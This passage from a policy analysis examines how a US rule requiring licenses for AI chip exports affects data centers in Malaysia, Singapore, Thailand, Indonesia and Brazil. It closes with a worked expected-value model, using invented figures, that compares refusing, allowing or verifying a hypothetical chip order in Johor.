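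By December 6, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was calling the restrictions "quite worrying", but under control for now. Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reports that he asked two ministers to assess the damage and warned that tens of thousands of workers could be affected. He also wanted Southeast Asian countries to take a common position and had begun talks with Singapore. Industry leaders and economists asked for clearer guidance and government support, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026).

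### Market reactions and forecasts

The best-measured effect so far is a fall in share prices. MN Holdings, a Malaysian data center stock, fell by as much as 19.35% during trading on November 17, the day after the rule became public, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). That figure reflects how worried investors were at the day's low point, not how many chips Malaysian companies will fail to get.

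Banks had already become cautious. Banking executives said in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) that about half of financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stopped. The article appeared on November 13, three days before BIS released the rule, so the rule's text cannot have caused the halt. The Megaspeed affair and the expectation of new controls are more likely causes. If so, smuggling itself causes some of the harm to lawful operators, because lenders can't easily tell which projects will turn out to have a barred customer.

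A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left. He expected trouble for projects that rely heavily on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project, now in Shanghai, said that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

That last forecast comes from one unnamed person, whose own explanation weakens it. He said operators may have locked in the price of electricity by reserving it long before they needed it, and set aside half for Chinese clients. Some of that capacity might never have been built, whatever the rules. The effect will also vary between companies, since some Malaysian data centers mainly run social media and online shops, and the remote access control excludes commercial recommender systems.

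### Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

A government spokesperson first defended Singapore as a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies that used their ties to Singapore to evade other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026)). Two ministries are consulting companies and US officials about ways to give Singapore businesses "trusted access" to the chips (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026)). The ministries have not said what that would involve. One possibility is an agreement that trades inspections for faster licenses.

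Thailand's vice minister for commerce told CNBC that her country was prepared for the rule, did not want to become a transshipment hub and would examine data centers more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect operations and investment. Its officials had raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary earlier in the year and reportedly found server racks without the expected chips. Data center companies were still working out what to do. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American operator Digital Realty, pointed out that the rule was only interim (Ang).

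The rule threatens a profitable business in all four Southeast Asian countries. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes the region's appeal as a place where American chips could meet Chinese demand. Operators now need a license to use those chips to serve large Chinese customers.

Brazil's exposure is different because the country does not appear in the known smuggling cases and is still trying to attract data centers. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, writes that the license requirement could affect the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer and private projects that the Redata incentive program is meant to encourage, but stresses that the rule is not a general embargo. The government is assessing the impact (Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips*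 (2026)). In the newspaper column *Data center no Brasil*, Souza argues that the rule targets the computing Brazil hopes to sell abroad, and uses a data center for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, as the example.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticizes BIS for giving no country-by-country evidence for its choice of the five. Bureaucracy Times is a minor outlet, but the criticism is reasonable because, without published criteria, Brazil and Thailand, for example, cannot know what they would have to do to get off the list.

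### Who gains from the American exclusion

Suppose an American cloud provider and a Malaysian one each order 4,096 chips for Johor on the same day in December. The American company can normally take delivery as soon as the chips are ready, while the Malaysian one has to wait for a license it may not get. A customer who needs computing power in January will probably sign with the American provider and may stay with it for years.

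Companies from allied countries get no such advantage. A Japanese cloud provider needs a destination-based license for chips in Johor that it would not need for the same chips in Osaka. This difference is hard to justify on security grounds if the provider has a good record and would admit inspectors.

When an American company wins the customer, Malaysian builders, electricity suppliers and landlords still get business. But a local company would rather run the chips than house them, because in the earlier Johor example the hall brings in about $50 million a year in cloud income, compared with $9 million in rent. Nvidia may sell the same number of chips either way.

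American providers must follow the remote access control, so the exclusion does not let them take over all the business that Malaysian operators had with large Chinese tenants. Some of that demand may go to China's own data centers, and some may go unmet.

### Have the controls pushed buyers to Chinese chips?

Nvidia has lost most of its lawful market for advanced AI chips in China. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that the company's share had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years, and in October 2025 he put it at zero. Nvidia has an interest in presenting the controls as costly, but its accounts also show a large loss. When the US government began requiring a license for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter.

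Nvidia's weak H20 sales after Washington started licensing the chip again in August 2025 are harder to blame on American controls. By then, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors, and Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October, and attributed the lack of large orders to geopolitics and growing competition. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips.

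The H200 followed a similar course. BIS relaxed its review policy for that class of chip in January 2026, but Nvidia says China has strictly limited imports. So by late 2025, permission from Washington was no longer enough to bring the sales back.

Critics of the controls can argue, with some justification, that Beijing restricts Nvidia because it no longer trusts the United States to keep supplying chips. The controls probably sped up China's pursuit of self-sufficiency in chips, but this was already a national goal by 2015, seven years before the first AI chip controls. Lawful market share also leaves out smuggled chips, which supplied roughly a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025 if Epoch's median estimate is right. That would suggest that many Chinese buyers still preferred Nvidia chips when they could get them.

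Huawei's limited production makes it less of a threat outside China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Kessler's estimate was probably low, and Huawei may have more chips to export in future.

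Huawei's known export efforts in 2025 were small. Bloomberg reported that the company had offered chips in the low thousands to buyers in the Gulf and Thailand. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Huawei chips, fewer than in the hypothetical Johor order, and then withdrew the statement. BIS had just warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and without a license. A Malaysian operator that also wants Nvidia chips would take a considerable risk by ignoring that warning.

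For now, a refused buyer in Johor is therefore more likely to rent from an American provider, settle for weaker chips or postpone its plans than to install 4,096 Huawei chips. That could change within a few years if Huawei's output keeps growing.

### The dispute over lost sales

The Semiconductor Industry Association and Nvidia both opposed the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, arguing that it would give foreign markets to competitors. Lost sales would also hurt chip companies in the longer term, because sales fund their research and programmers who learn one company's software tend to stay with its chips. US policy has undergone three major changes since January 2025, which gives foreign buyers some reason to worry, and a buyer who fears another change may choose a less capable supplier that seems more dependable.

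Security analysts who want tighter rules answer that American companies sell nearly all the chips they can make, so a chip that does not go to a risky buyer usually goes to a safer one. The government partly accepts this reasoning, and its January 2026 policy requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not divert foundry capacity from American customers. The argument is strong only while chips are scarce, before Nvidia has unsold stock. Even then, a sale to another buyer does not help the Malaysian company that loses the chips.

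Some members of Congress treat lost sales to China as the purpose of the policy. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule by saying that the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). He did not say in that statement how many sales to Malaysian or Brazilian customers he would give up to stop a given amount of diversion.

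Supporters of location checks say the checks would allow more sales, because officials could approve buyers they now have to refuse or delay. The Chip Security Act would allow Commerce to recommend looser rules for chips with such checks, but it would not require BIS to adopt them. If BIS added the checks and kept the same waiting times, lawful buyers would face both. The claim would be easier to test if BIS offered a fixed deadline, say 30 days, for deciding applications that include timed replies and surprise inspections.

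### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration has a separate program to promote sales. A July 2025 executive order required the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" export packages. Each package includes chips, servers, networking, cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The government can provide loans, guarantees, insurance and diplomatic help for the packages it selects.

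Each proposal must name the target countries and explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, so officials can check who will have custody of the chips before they promise support. The companies must also comply with export controls, rules on outbound investment and policies on end users. The order does not exempt sales from licensing, so if a package supplies Nvidia chips to a Malaysian operator, the seller still has to apply to BIS.

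The program and the November rule could conflict, with one office financing a data center in Kuala Lumpur while another takes months to review its chips. A single review of security and financing would prevent that. It would also let local operators compete, if Commerce accepted packages that they run under strict conditions as readily as packages that American cloud providers run.

### Refusal, sale or verified sale for the Johor order

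BIS could refuse the Johor order, let the sale go ahead without conditions, or approve it with inspections, location checks and usage reports. Which policy is best for the United States depends on how likely diversion is, how much harm it would do and what a lost sale costs. A simple model makes the trade-off visible. All its values are invented:

- p is the chance that the buyer diverts the order if nobody checks
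- B is what the United States gains from a lawful sale compared with a refusal, here $100 million
- H is the harm from a diverted order after subtracting what the seller earned, here $1 billion
- e is the share of diversions that verification prevents, here 80%
- w is the share of lawful buyers who walk away because of the checks, here 10%
- C is the cost of the checks, here $1 million.

With refusal as zero, the expected values are:

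unconditional sale = (1 − p) × B − p × H

verified sale = (1 − p) × (1 − w) × B − p × (1 − e) × H − C

If the chance of diversion is 5%, an unconditional sale is worth $95 million − $50 million = $45 million. A verified sale is worth $85.5 million − $10 million − $1 million = $74.5 million, so BIS should choose verification. The table shows the range of p in which each policy is best, first with the values above and then with one of them changed.

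| Assumption | Unconditional sale is best | Verified sale is best | Refusal is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values as above | p below 1.4% | 1.4% to 31% | above 31% |
| Checks prevent only 20% of diversions | below 5.2% | 5.2% to 10% | above 10% |
| Half of lawful buyers walk away | below 6% | 6% to 20% | above 20% |
| A lawful sale gains only $20 million | below 0.4% | 0.4% to 7.8% | above 7.8% |
| A diverted order does $200 million of harm | below 6.5% | 6.5% to 68% | above 68% |

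The gain from a lawful sale could easily be as low as $20 million if the Malaysian operator's customers would otherwise rent the same number of Nvidia chips from an American provider, since Nvidia would then lose little when BIS refuses the sale. If they would buy from Huawei and never come back, the gain could be well over $100 million. Evidence about Huawei's exports therefore matters a great deal to the choice.

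The worldwide rate is a rough starting point for p. Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3% of the roughly 20 million that American companies sold from 2022 through 2025. Under the first set of assumptions, verification is better than an unconditional sale even at that rate. The rate for new operators in Malaysia is probably higher, because the worldwide total includes huge sales to well-known American companies.

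An official cannot rely on an average when judging a sale to an operator whose unknown lender controls the board and has reserved 88% of the chips. The official might reasonably put the chance of diversion at 40%, which would make refusal the best policy in every row except the last. If the lender turned out to be a Canadian pension fund and the customer a Malaysian bank, the chance might fall to 3%, and a verified sale would be best in the first and fourth rows. An unconditional sale would be better in the other three, where weak checks, the loss of many lawful customers or less harm from diversion would make the benefit of verification too small to justify the burden.
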